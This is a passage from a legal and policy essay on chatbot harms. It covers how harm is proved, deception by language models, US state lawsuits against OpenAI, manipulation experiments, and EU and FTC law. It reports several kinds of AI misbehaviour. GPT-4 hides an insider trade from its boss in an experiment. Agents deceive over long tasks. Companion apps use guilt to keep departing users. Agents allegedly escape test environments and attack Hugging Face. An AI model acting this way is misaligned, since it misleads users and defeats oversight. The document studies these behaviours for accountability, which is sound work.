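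Some participants believed that their phones were listening to their conversations. Chapman and colleagues think these participants were probably mistaken about how the surveillance works, but consider their feeling legitimate. Calo's theory supports the same conclusion, since a false belief that one is being watched can cause subjective harm even without a violation.

Only 11 reports, or 3 percent, described manipulation. Manipulation may be rare, or people may not notice when it succeeds, and victims' own accounts cannot show which. The survey's design also affects the other figures. The sample was not nationally representative, and participants started from a list of privacy problems and then had to explain how each incident had caused "discomfort or harm", which presupposes some ill effect. The study was not about chatbots, so its percentages cannot show how often chatbots cause these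 harms.

### When anyone needs to prove harm

Because fear and lost autonomy are so hard to prove, courts could ask for proof of them less often. Citron and Solove argue that courts should require a plaintiff to show harm only to the extent that she seeks compensation, because compensation is supposed to match a loss. When the aim is deterrence, a court needs to decide how large a penalty will change companies' behavior. When the aim is what lawyers call equity, meaning to stop or repair a wrong by means other than compensation, a court can order a company to end a practice whether or not anyone has measured its effects.

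Citron and Solove's main example is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a US law against unsolicited telemarketing. It lets people sue for $500 per violation, or $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly, without having to prove a loss. Private suits matter because regulators can handle so few cases. In one year, the Federal Communications Commission received 47,704 complaints and issued 23 citations. Melody Stoops bought 35 cell phones to catch telemarketers and sue them, but a court dismissed her case because the calls had not invaded her privacy. Citron and Solove think the court overlooked the law's purpose, since Congress wanted to encourage people to catch companies breaking the law, as Stoops had done.

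The difference between compensation and deterrence is especially large in the invented-sources case. If the company saved $20 million by not checking its citations, and companies that do this have a one-in-four chance of having to pay a penalty, the penalty must exceed $80 million before checking becomes the cheaper option. Calculating that figure doesn't require measuring what any user suffered. Compensation could be far too low or far too high for deterrence. Paying ten million users five cents each would total $500,000, and few people would sue for five cents, while paying them $500 each would total $5 billion.

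Citron and Solove acknowledge the second danger. They warn that even tiny payments to enormous numbers of people can put a company out of business, and that class actions, in which many people sue together, often settle quickly on terms that mainly benefit the lawyers. They propose letting courts set the amount that would deter. But judges rarely know what a company saved or how likely it was to face a penalty, and without a measured loss they have little else to guide them.

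US law follows the proposal only in part. The Illinois Supreme Court allows people to sue under the state's biometric privacy law without proving an actual injury, but the US Supreme Court held in *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016) and *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that a plaintiff in federal court needs a concrete harm even where Congress has created a right to sue. Regulators have more freedom. The FTC can treat a practice as unfair if it does "a small harm to a large number of people", which might describe the invented sources. It does not usually count emotional harm as substantial enough to make a practice unfair, so in the companion case it would do better to allege deception. It would then need to show that the chatbot's claim was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to her detriment, but it would not have to measure anyone's distress.

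Even under Citron and Solove's proposal, legislators have to think about harm when they write the law. Citron and Solove say that legislators who do not understand the full range of privacy harms will write laws that protect people too little. If a statute fined companies whenever their chatbots claimed to be human, the woman would not have to prove her distress in court. But the legislators who passed it would still have to explain why the lie is worth prohibiting, including when the user enjoys it and never finds out.

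## Deception by a language model

To deceive someone is to cause or sustain a false belief in them. Definitions differ on what else is required, especially on whether the deceiver must intend it. The question of intent matters more for language models than for people because researchers disagree on what it would mean for a model to intend anything.

### Error, fabrication and indifference to truth

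A model makes an error when it gives the wrong opening year for a bridge because the texts it learned from had the year wrong. If those texts never mentioned the bridge and the model produces a plausible year anyway, the answer is a fabrication, which engineers often call a hallucination. Invented sources are also fabrications. Errors and fabrications can both give a reader a false belief, even if that effect played no part in why the model produced them.

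In *On Bullshit* (2005), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished the liar, who keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, from the bullshitter, who does not care whether what he says is true. Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) argued in *ChatGPT Is Bullshit* that language models resemble the bullshitter because their basic task is to produce plausible text. But companies also train their models to give correct answers, so the description fits some models and topics better than others.

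A language model can deceive someone using only true statements. For example, an assistant that recommends a hotel by quoting only its good reviews can mislead a traveler, and checking each sentence for accuracy would not reveal the deception.

### Intent, effect and mechanism

If deception requires intent, a man who gives a stranger wrong directions in good faith has not deceived her. This definition matches ordinary usage, but anyone who applies it to a language model has to decide whether the model has aims.

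A definition by effect avoids that problem. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) discusses a well-known one by Park and colleagues, under which an AI system deceives when it systematically leads people to false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. The system does not need beliefs or goals of its own, so the definition is very broad. It covers bluffing in games, flattery of users, and fraud that a human commits with AI-generated text.

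Shkolnikov finds this breadth useful for classifying risks but too coarse to explain why a model produced a misleading answer. He imagines a system that flips a coin to fill in each of two blanks, whether it will trade on insider information and whether it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, the result is that it will trade and will not admit it. This looks like a plan to deceive, even though the two coin flips are independent.

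He therefore defines deceit by how the output came about. A system commits deceit when it misrepresents information it has, with the intent both to mislead the recipient and to achieve an objective, which may come from the system or from outside. To look for this in a language model, one has to know how it writes. From the text so far, the model computes a score for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A selection rule then picks one, often partly at random. Shkolnikov describes four mistakes that researchers can make about this process:

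- **Deferred commitment** is treating a later report as proof of an earlier hidden choice. Suppose a model agrees to pick a secret number, replies only "DONE" and later says the number was 7. If its state was identical in every run until the final answer, and the answers still differ between runs, it had not settled on a number in advance.
- **Selection misattribution** is treating a false answer as the one the model favored, when the model gave the truthful answer a higher score and a random draw picked the false one.
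- **Utility misattribution** is treating a preference for a false answer as deceit without showing that the benefit of misleading someone contributed to it. A model that has made an insider trade protects its gains by denying it. A model that has made no trade gains nothing by confessing to one. If it favors both falsehoods equally, there is no evidence of deceit.
- **Emergence misattribution** is crediting the model with inventing a deceptive strategy that came from its instructions or training data.

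In the companion case, this account can give a very different result from a definition by effect. Suppose the chatbot has a 3 percent chance of claiming to be human the first time a user asks. If 1,000 users ask, about 30 get the false answer. The truthful answer was more likely in all 30 conversations, so these answers are not evidence of deceit in Shkolnikov's sense, but 30 people now believe something false. The chatbot also computes its later replies from text that includes the false claim, so one unlucky draw could lead to months of consistent lies.

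Better evidence of deceit would come from comparing users who would leave if they learned the truth with users who would stay. If the chatbot claimed to be human more often to those who would leave, it would be lying partly because the lie keeps users. Shkolnikov ran guessing-game and stock-trading experiments on two families of models with public parameters. He found that deceptive-looking behavior can arise without a deceptive mechanism. But he also found direct evidence that what the recipient knows can affect a model's preference for a deceptive answer, so such a mechanism is possible in practice.

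Shkolnikov's fourth distinction matters less for identifying harm than for explaining the model's behavior. In an experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, GPT-4 played an investment manager, traded on an insider tip and then hid this from its fictional boss. Shkolnikov objects that the prompt supplied the role and the objective, so the experiment does not show that the model originated the deception. But he accepts that such behavior can be harmful, and a real client would be just as misinformed whether or not the model originated the deception.

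### What reporters and courts can establish

Someone who reports an incident usually has a transcript or a few screenshots. These can show that an answer was false, and the person who received it can say whether she believed it. But the reporter normally cannot see the model's scores or rerun the conversation with one fact changed, so only a definition based on effect works for a first report. The entry can leave the mechanism open until the company, or an investigator with access to the model, has tested it.

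A reporter should submit the whole conversation where possible, because a companion chatbot can deceive over months and a single screenshot may capture very little of that. In *LH-Deception*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had one AI agent work through 14 linked consulting tasks while another supervised it. Random events, such as the loss of survey data, put the first agent under pressure to cover up problems. After the last task, a separate auditor compared the complete record with a fixed list of signs of deception. Some of the 11 models tested seemed honest in short tests but deceived over the longer run, often through escalating misstatements that only the full record revealed. The study was a simulation, and even the supervisor's falling trust was a score that an AI agent produced.

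Courts routinely infer people's intentions from documents and conduct, and discovery can give them a company's internal messages, its instructions to the model and its test results. They look for the intent of the people who ran the company. Expert evidence about the mechanism could help show what those people knew or should have foreseen, and the court would not have to rule on whether a model can intend something.

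### The model, the company and the user

Nobody can sue a model, because it is not a legal person, so a complaint that a model deceived someone has to be made against whoever built, instructed or used it. A company can also deceive people by describing its product falsely, even if the model never misleads anyone. And a user can direct a model to deceive a third person, as when a swindler has a chatbot write love letters. In such cases, Shkolnikov attributes the deceptive objective to the human, unless the model itself selects misleading behavior for its expected effect.

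In the companion case, the company might have instructed the chatbot to deny being a machine, or forbidden this and failed to prevent it, or another user might have created the character and told it to pose as human. The woman would hold the same false belief in each version, but the fault would differ. A company that gave the instruction lied to her through its product. One that tried to prevent the lie has a better defense, which weakens if it receives complaints and leaves the behavior in place.

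### Why misrepresentation law fails the companion user

US tort law has two main claims for people who relied on a false statement. The details vary by state, but the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977), an influential summary of US case law by the American Law Institute, gives the usual elements. For fraudulent misrepresentation, the plaintiff must show that:

1. the defendant made a false representation;
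2. the defendant knew it was false, or lacked the confidence in it that he stated or implied;
3. he made it to induce her to act or to refrain from acting;
4. she justifiably relied on it; and
5. she lost money as a result.

Negligent misrepresentation requires only that the speaker failed to take reasonable care, not that he knew the information was false. But the *Restatement* limits it to false information that someone supplies, in the course of business or where he has a financial interest, to guide others in their business transactions. The plaintiff must again show justifiable reliance and financial loss.

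Indifference to truth can satisfy the second element of fraud. In the English case *Derry v. Peek* (1889), the House of Lords held that fraud includes false statements that a person makes recklessly, without caring whether they are true. But the company itself must be indifferent. A model that produces text without regard to truth does not make its developer reckless if the developer worked hard to prevent false answers.

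The woman in the companion case could establish most of the elements of fraud if the company told its chatbot to claim to be human. The claim was false, the company knew it, and the likely purpose was to keep her using the app. She relied on the claim when she confided in the chatbot and spent her evenings with it. The company might answer that its terms of service disclosed that the chatbot was not human and that her reliance was unreasonable, but months of direct assurances weigh against a clause few people read.

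Her claim fails on the last element because the service was free. If she had paid $20 a month for six months, she could point to a loss of $120, although the lie and her distress would have been the same. Some state courts let fraud victims recover for distress, but the *Restatement* rule covers only financial loss. A claim for negligent misrepresentation would fail sooner, because she was not seeking guidance for a business transaction.

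In the invented-sources case, a consultant who loses a client because her report cites a nonexistent article has suffered a financial loss and was using the assistant for business. A reader who only comes away with a mistaken view of history has lost no money and was not using it for business. In the voter's case, an appeal to guilt is not a statement of fact, while a false claim that the polls were about to close would be, but it cost him no money.

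### The Federal Trade Commission's standard

Consumer protection law does not require proof that any particular person lost something. The FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983) sets out three elements. First, there must be a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead. Second, the Commission judges it from the perspective of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. Third, it must be material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's choice or conduct regarding a product or service. None of these elements concerns the company's intent, and the issue is whether a practice is likely to mislead, "rather than whether it causes actual deceptions".

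The FTC's deception standard requires only a weak link to harm. The Commission treats injury as likely if people would have chosen differently without the deception, and its statement calls injury and materiality "different names for the same concept". According to an outline of advertising law from NYIPLA, a New York association of intellectual property lawyers, the FTC need not prove actual injury to consumers.

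The FTC's 1983 statement on deception was controversial. BBB National Programs' *Politics Aside, Advertising Gains Guidance on Deception and Substantiation in the 1980s* recounts that the agency's chairman, James Miller, wanted Congress to require evidence of consumer injury. By contrast, two commissioners dissented from the statement because they feared that its wording would protect consumers less than the older test of whether a claim had a "tendency and capacity to mislead".

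The companion case fits the standard well. The FTC presumes that express claims and information about a product's central characteristics are material, and whether a companion is a person is surely central. If a company aims a product at a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would react, so a company selling an app to lonely people could not argue that software engineers would have doubted the claim. Fine print may not cure a misleading claim, and a company that uses deception to make first contact with a customer may break the law even if the customer learns the truth later. It would not be a defense that the woman enjoyed the conversations.

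The standard also has limits that help companies. It does not cover every misunderstanding, and the Commission's example is a consumer who thinks all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. The FTC also generally does not pursue exaggerations that ordinary consumers do not take seriously, but it acted against a seller who called a television antenna an "electronic miracle" because the rest of the advertising led people to take the phrase seriously. A company that calls its assistant brilliant is probably safe, but one that says its assistant provides real sources is making a factual claim that a librarian can check.

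The persuasion case fits the FTC's deception test least well, because materiality concerns choices about a product or service, and voting is not such a choice. The FTC would have to argue that the voter would have stopped using the assistant if he had known how it was treating him. The agency's separate test for unfair practices raises other questions, which belong in the discussion of manipulation.

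Individuals cannot sue under the FTC Act. But many states have their own consumer protection laws that use similar tests, and state attorneys general have begun applying those laws to chatbots.

### The state suits against OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states coordinated the suits and use the same outside lawyers, and that the complaints contain large identical passages.

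The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful, and they emphasize its claims to parents. They also allege that it falsely described ChatGPT as trustworthy and reliable. They say the company's nonprofit origins, its pledge of computing power for safety research and its app's age ratings contributed to a false appearance of safety.

Most of the harms the states cite are physical or could lead to physical injury. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged or failed to discourage violence and suicide, gave dangerous medical advice and reinforced delusions. They also cite bad tax advice and one intangible harm, damage to critical thinking. The states also complain that some models flatter users and mimic human emotion to make users dependent.

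All eight suits rely on state consumer protection law. Nebraska sues under its Consumer Protection Act, its Uniform Deceptive Trade Practices Act and its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, according to KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026). Montana adds a claim under its privacy law, according to Bernard and Hendrix. Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction.

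OpenAI responded that it has already built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. According to company figures also reported by Levy (2026) in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, and teenage users spend less than 15 minutes a day on it on average. Some teenagers could still use it far more than the average, and the heaviest users are the most likely to become dependent. A spokesperson said OpenAI wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

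Florida had sued earlier, on June 1, and its suit is closer to the companion case. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of deceptive practices under a test almost identical to the FTC's. It alleges, among other deceptions, that ChatGPT falsely represents itself as having human characteristics through first-person pronouns, emotive language and similar features. This claim is weaker than the woman's because a chatbot that writes "I" has not said that it is human, and most adults know that ChatGPT is not human. The argument is stronger for young children.

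Florida also addresses whether consumer protection law can cover the many chatbots that are free. It alleges that OpenAI engages in trade because users give it either money or valuable data, and the state's statute covers providing a service "whether by sale, rental, or otherwise". On that reading, Florida law would cover a free companion app, although India's Consumer Protection Act might exclude it.

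The reliability claims are relevant to the invented sources. Florida quotes OpenAI's description of a research feature as producing "cited, structured outputs" useful for literature reviews, and alleges that the company's advertisements do not disclose that ChatGPT can invent information. OpenAI could point to the notice in the chat window that ChatGPT can make mistakes. A court would then have to decide whether that general warning is enough to correct a specific promise about cited outputs.

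Florida's complaint also includes a count of fraudulent misrepresentation, which shows how fraud law differs from consumer protection law. The state alleges that consumers relied on OpenAI's claims that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers, but the damage it cites in that count is self-harm, cognitive decline and addiction, with no financial loss. It also alleges that OpenAI "has known, or should have known" the truth, and "should have known" describes negligence better than fraud. The consumer protection counts have neither problem. They allow penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and "willful" there includes what a company should have known.

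California's November 16 suit against OpenAI concerns the company's statements about how it tests its models. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI had misled the public by promising secure test environments and robust monitoring. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports a further allegation that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents but disclosed only 27 to the public. These allegations concern deception by the company and do not depend on a chatbot having told a user anything false.

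California bases its claims on its Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which is interference with rights that a community shares. It seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the competition law. OpenAI acknowledged in August that models had bypassed its controls and said it was strengthening its safeguards. It also said the July incident had not affected its customers' data.

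Texas has also brought consumer protection claims, over harmful advice and addiction among children (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). The only ruling in Florida's case came in September, when a federal judge sent it back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Later that month, Florida asked for a temporary injunction to keep minors off ChatGPT and to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The claims of deception in all these suits remain allegations.

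### Careless speech and a duty to tell the truth

Consumer protection law mostly covers a company's claims about its product. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Legal Duty to Tell the Truth?* (2024), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argue that the law should also cover the product's output. They use the term "careless speech" for answers that are plausible, helpful and confident but contain factual errors, misleading references or biased information. An answer can qualify even if no one intended the falsehood and it does little damage by itself. They fear that such answers will together slowly lower the quality of shared knowledge, with risks for science, education and democracy.

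The three authors searched European law for an existing duty of truthfulness and found only limited ones for particular sectors. They propose a legal duty for providers to reduce careless speech and to bring their models closer to the truth through open, democratic processes. They base this duty on the obligations of scientists, teachers, archives and libraries, and on a German case that held Google responsible for defamatory search suggestions.

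The proposal would cover the invented sources without anyone having to find a user who relied on one. One objection is that it would let the state decide what is true. A company facing penalties for false answers might also make its model refuse to discuss disputed subjects, depriving readers of lawful information.

In the United States, the objection has a constitutional basis. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having received military medals. The leading opinion denied that false statements lose First Amendment protection merely because they are false, and it distinguished laws against fraud, where a falsehood causes a legally recognized harm. A general duty of truthfulness is meant to apply without proof of individual harm, so it would be open to the same challenge.

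One reply is that a language model has no opinions to protect, but courts have not settled this. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of the case, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. In a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, a widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan his attack. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports her argument that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct. Even if she wins, her case is about help with violence, which differs from careless falsehood. Readers may also have their own right to receive information, whoever or whatever produced it.

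A more promising reply is to regulate how careful the company is instead of whether each answer is true. A rule could require an assistant to check that an article exists before citing it, or to indicate when it has found no source. Neither requirement depends on an official view of history or medicine, so a company could comply with both and still publish an answer that a government dislikes. By contrast, the people enforcing a duty to give correct answers about the causes of a war would have to choose between historians.

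## Manipulation by a language model

Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing a person's reasoning or exploiting its weaknesses. The assistant manipulated the undecided voter by using guilt and false urgency. Most of what it told him may have been true, so requiring it to check its sources would not have helped him.

The assistant could have won his vote in other ways. It could have persuaded him, in the narrow sense of giving him reasons to weigh, such as a candidate's voting record. It could have coerced him by threatening to publish his private messages, leaving him no acceptable alternative. Or it could have deceived him about a candidate's tax plans. Telling him that his late father would be ashamed of him differs from all three, because the remark gives him no reason to prefer either candidate, contains no threat, and may be true. The categories can overlap. For example, a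 false claim that the polls are about to close deceives him, and it also manipulates him by leaving him no time to think.

### Hidden influence and careless influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily discover by trying to work out what was affecting his decision. They think it harms his autonomy, his capacity to make choices for reasons he accepts as his own. Someone who does not know what is steering him cannot take it into account. On this view, manipulation can harm a person even if it leads him to a good decision.

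Under this definition, the false urgency counts as manipulation because it was hidden from the voter for as long as he believed it. The guilt may not count. If he noticed that the assistant was trying to make him feel guilty and gave in anyway, he acted on a bad reason, but this was not manipulation because the attempt wasn't hidden from him.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, rejects the view that manipulation is hidden influence, using a counterexample from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels so guilty that she cancels. Janice may know exactly what her father is doing, yet it still looks like manipulation. Klenk also objects that, on the hidden-influence view, whether conduct counts as manipulation depends on how alert the target is, which suggests that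 the remedy is to educate the public. The view is also awkward for incident reporting, because a user who notices a guilt trip as it happens and reports it would be reporting a failed attempt, while the people it worked on would find out later or never.

Klenk instead defines manipulation as careless influence. The manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and picks a method without caring whether it shows the person any reasons they may have to do so. By this definition, a parent who gets a toddler to eat by pretending the spoon is an airplane is manipulating the child. Klenk accepts that such cases count as manipulation because he does not regard manipulation as wrong in itself.

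Under this definition, both the guilt and the urgency count, whether or not the voter noticed them. The definition also suits language models. Training a model on whatever wins people over favors effective words whether or not they reveal reasons, even if nobody at the company intends to hide anything. The invented sources are harder to fit under either definition, because an assistant that makes up a citation to fill a gap is usually not trying to steer the reader toward any particular belief.

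The voter can be content with his choice without endorsing how he came to make it, so his contentment does not settle whether the assistant manipulated him. Someone could show him that the polls were open for another six hours and ask whether he still accepts the way he decided. If he does, it is harder to say that he lost any autonomy. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be successfully manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so a loss of autonomy needs its own empirical evidence. If that is right, the transcript could prove that the assistant manipulated the voter without proving that it harmed his autonomy.

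### Process harm and outcome harm

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind distinguish two ways manipulation can be harmful. "Process harm" is the harm of having one's reasoning undermined, which they consider present in all manipulation. "Outcome harm" occurs only if the manipulation changes what the person believes or does, and the change goes against the person's interests. A shopkeeper who gives in to a guilt trip and votes for a tax that ruins his shop suffers both harms.

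Process harm resembles what Feinberg called a non-harmful wrong. It counts as a harm in his sense only if people have an interest in making up their own minds and manipulation sets back that interest even when it has no other effect. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists reduced autonomy as a fundamental harm, but it also defines harm as being worse off overall than without the AI companion or with a more responsibly designed one. A user could therefore lose some autonomy and still be better off overall.

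This distinction determines whether a reporting scheme keeps the voter's case. Suppose a friend of his submits the transcript. If the scheme records only outcome harm, reviewers have to determine whether he would have voted differently and whether he is worse off, and they will probably reject the report. Near-miss rules would not necessarily help, because a bad outcome may never have been likely. If the scheme records process harm, reviewers can find the false deadline and the appeal to guilt in the transcript and enter the case the same day.

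Looking at process is also practical for developers, because they can count manipulative messages before a model is released and before anyone is harmed. If such messages reliably changed people's minds, the count would also predict how much the model would influence people. Akbulut and colleagues tested whether the count predicts influence.

### The Google DeepMind experiments

The nine studies had 10,101 participants: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India. They covered public policy, finance and health, and used Gemini 3 Pro, a model from late 2025.

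Participants first marked their position on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards with one-sided arguments and did not talk to an AI. The others exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model, which had a hidden goal of winning them over to one side. For half of these people, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative techniques ("explicit steering"). For the rest, they gave it only the goal and told it not to invent facts or deceive anyone ("non-explicit steering"). Participants then marked their position again and made two decisions that seemed to have real consequences:

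- **Public policy:** They discussed proposals such as letting the police use live facial recognition. They could then sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group.
- **Finance:** They divided an imaginary $1,000, or a local equivalent, between a steady fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and invest a small bonus.
- **Health:** They compared two supplements, for example for sleep. They could then ask to consult a health adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial supply.

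The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, as the researchers explained afterwards.

*Propensity* was the share of the model's messages that contained at least one of eight manipulative cues. These were appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, vilifying an out-group, casting doubt on the people and institutions around the participant, casting doubt on the participant's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. Another language model counted these messages, but only for public policy, where the researchers had checked its judgments.

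*Efficacy* measured how often participants changed their beliefs or acted, compared with those who read the cards. A belief "flipped" if it crossed the midpoint to the model's side. It was "strengthened" if the participant did not start out opposed and moved at least half the remaining distance to full agreement.

The model used manipulative cues in 30.3 percent of its messages under explicit steering, and in 8.8 percent when it was given only a goal.

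The table gives the effects as odds ratios. A ratio above 1 means the outcome was more likely with the model than with the cards. In finance, for example, 314 of the 504 people who began on the opposite side flipped after talking to the model without explicit steering, odds of 1.65 to 1. Among people who read the cards, 153 of 435 flipped, odds of 0.54 to 1. Dividing the first odds by the second gives a ratio of 3.05. An asterisk means the 95 percent confidence interval excludes 1.

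| Outcome (explicit / non-explicit steering) | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | 1.46* / 1.39* | 4.76* / 3.53* | 1.04 / 0.73* |
| Flipped belief | 2.10* / 1.83* | 3.44* / 3.05* | 1.42* / 0.79 |
| Signed a petition or asked for advice | 1.34* / 1.25* | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Committed money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52* / 1.38* | 1.16 / 1.02 |

The model had its largest effects in finance. In health it often did no better than the cards, and without explicit steering it strengthened fewer beliefs than they did. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safeguards on health topics made it repetitive, and that the health cards, which looked like customer reviews, may have been unusually convincing. Results in India also differed significantly from those in the United States or the United Kingdom in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a test in one country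 may not predict results in another.

The frequency of manipulative cues did not reliably predict their effect. In public policy, explicit steering more than tripled the share of messages with a cue but did not produce significantly more changed beliefs, signatures or donations. Steering had some effect in finance, where the model strengthened 49 percent of beliefs with it and 42 percent without it, and in health, where the model flipped 55 percent with it and 41 percent without it.

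Participants were less likely to move toward the model's side when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it vilified an out-group or cast doubt on their surroundings. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. The model may also have appealed to guilt mainly when a participant was already resisting. Still, a transcript with many appeals to guilt is weak evidence that those appeals changed the voter's mind.

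The efficacy figures cover every kind of persuasion. The model also gave participants information and arguments, so the extra people who changed their minds in finance were not necessarily manipulated. No one measured whether the new beliefs went against the participants' interests, which outcome harm requires. The propensity figures depend on an imperfect judge. It was correct on about 95 percent of clear examples but agreed with human raters on only 57 percent of a set of difficult ones, and real incidents are likely to include many difficult cases.

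### When users say goodbye

The DeepMind study did not cover companionship, where a company can profit just by keeping a user talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what companion apps do when a user tries to leave.

They first tested six popular apps, with the language model GPT-4o playing the users. The simulated user said goodbye after four exchanges, and the researchers classified the app's reply. They collected 200 replies from each app. The share of manipulative replies was 59 percent for PolyBuzz, 57 percent for Talkie, 31 percent for Replika, 26.5 percent for Character.ai and 13.5 percent for Chai, or 37.4 percent across the five. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs as a wellness product, gave no manipulative replies. It is therefore an example of what a more responsibly designed companion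 could look like, and Knox and colleagues use such a companion as one of their two comparisons for defining harm.

De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect on people by having 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each received one of six replies at random and could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The last column of the table shows their average ratings.

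| Reply to the goodbye | Extra seconds in the chat | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| "Grabs" the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that it did not get an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Asks whether the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
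| Says it exists only for the user and needs her | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

Statistical analysis linked the extra messages people sent after a manipulative reply to curiosity and anger, but not to enjoyment or guilt. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after such a reply, about three-quarters of the participants said again that they wanted to leave, and 43 percent answered politely. Another experiment with 1,160 people found that the "one more thing" reply worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

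The neutral farewell closed the conversation, while the other replies invited an answer, so some of the extra 82 seconds may reflect ordinary manners. People are likely to wait when they hear "one more thing," even from a friend who isn't manipulating them. The experiment also cannot show how such replies affect someone who has used an app for months, when guilt might matter more.

The reply that kept people longest did so by making them curious. Readers rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but they were no more likely to want to quit the app or warn others about it. A reporting scheme that relies on complaints would therefore miss this kind of manipulation, though it would pick up more overt kinds, such as a chatbot that pretends to grab the user's arm.

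### The European ban

The EU's AI Act prohibits some manipulative AI outright, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under Article 5(1)(a), an authority has to establish that:

1. someone placed an AI system on the EU market, put it into service or used it;
2. the system used subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones;
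3. the techniques had the aim or effect of materially distorting a person's behavior, by appreciably impairing his ability to make an informed decision;
4. he therefore took a decision that he would not otherwise have taken; and
5. this caused, or was reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to him, to someone else or to a group.

The company does not have to intend the harm. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices, which do not bind courts, recognize psychological harm as well as physical, financial and economic harm, so intangible harm can count if it is serious enough. To decide whether a harm is significant, an authority should consider its severity, its context and cumulative effects, how many people it affects and how intensely, how vulnerable they are, and whether it is lasting or reversible.

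The voter's case probably meets the first two steps and perhaps the third. The fourth is hard to prove, since he might have voted the same way without the assistant. The fifth is not met, because he has suffered none of the four kinds of harm. The guidelines mention wider damage to society mainly as something that can accompany those harms, so pointing to such damage does not help when the case involves only one man and he is content.

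The woman in the companion case has a better argument. The chatbot's claim to be human was a deceptive technique, and it plausibly changed her decision to confide in it. It is uncertain whether months of distress short of illness are a significant harm, though loneliness and a long deception would both count in her favor. Keeping a user in the chat for an extra minute and a half after a goodbye is not a significant harm on its own. If an app's replies made a user dependent on it over several months, an authority could add up the effects of those replies.

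Experiments can provide only part of the evidence for such a case. Akbulut and colleagues kept the harm in their studies well below the Act's threshold because seriously harming volunteers would be unethical.

Boine's doctoral thesis on EU law, *Unveiling Hidden Assumptions* (2025), argues that the ban covers too few manipulative practices because it rests on mistaken ideas about human rationality and free will. The third step is open to that criticism because it assumes that people make informed decisions unless something impairs their ability to do so. If most people choose a candidate or an app largely by habit and feeling, it is hard to say what an unimpaired decision would look like.

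### The FTC's unfairness test

In the United States, the closest general rule is the FTC's power to stop unfair practices, which is separate from its power over deception. The agency explained its approach in a 1980 policy statement, and Congress wrote the core of it into the FTC Act in 1994. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

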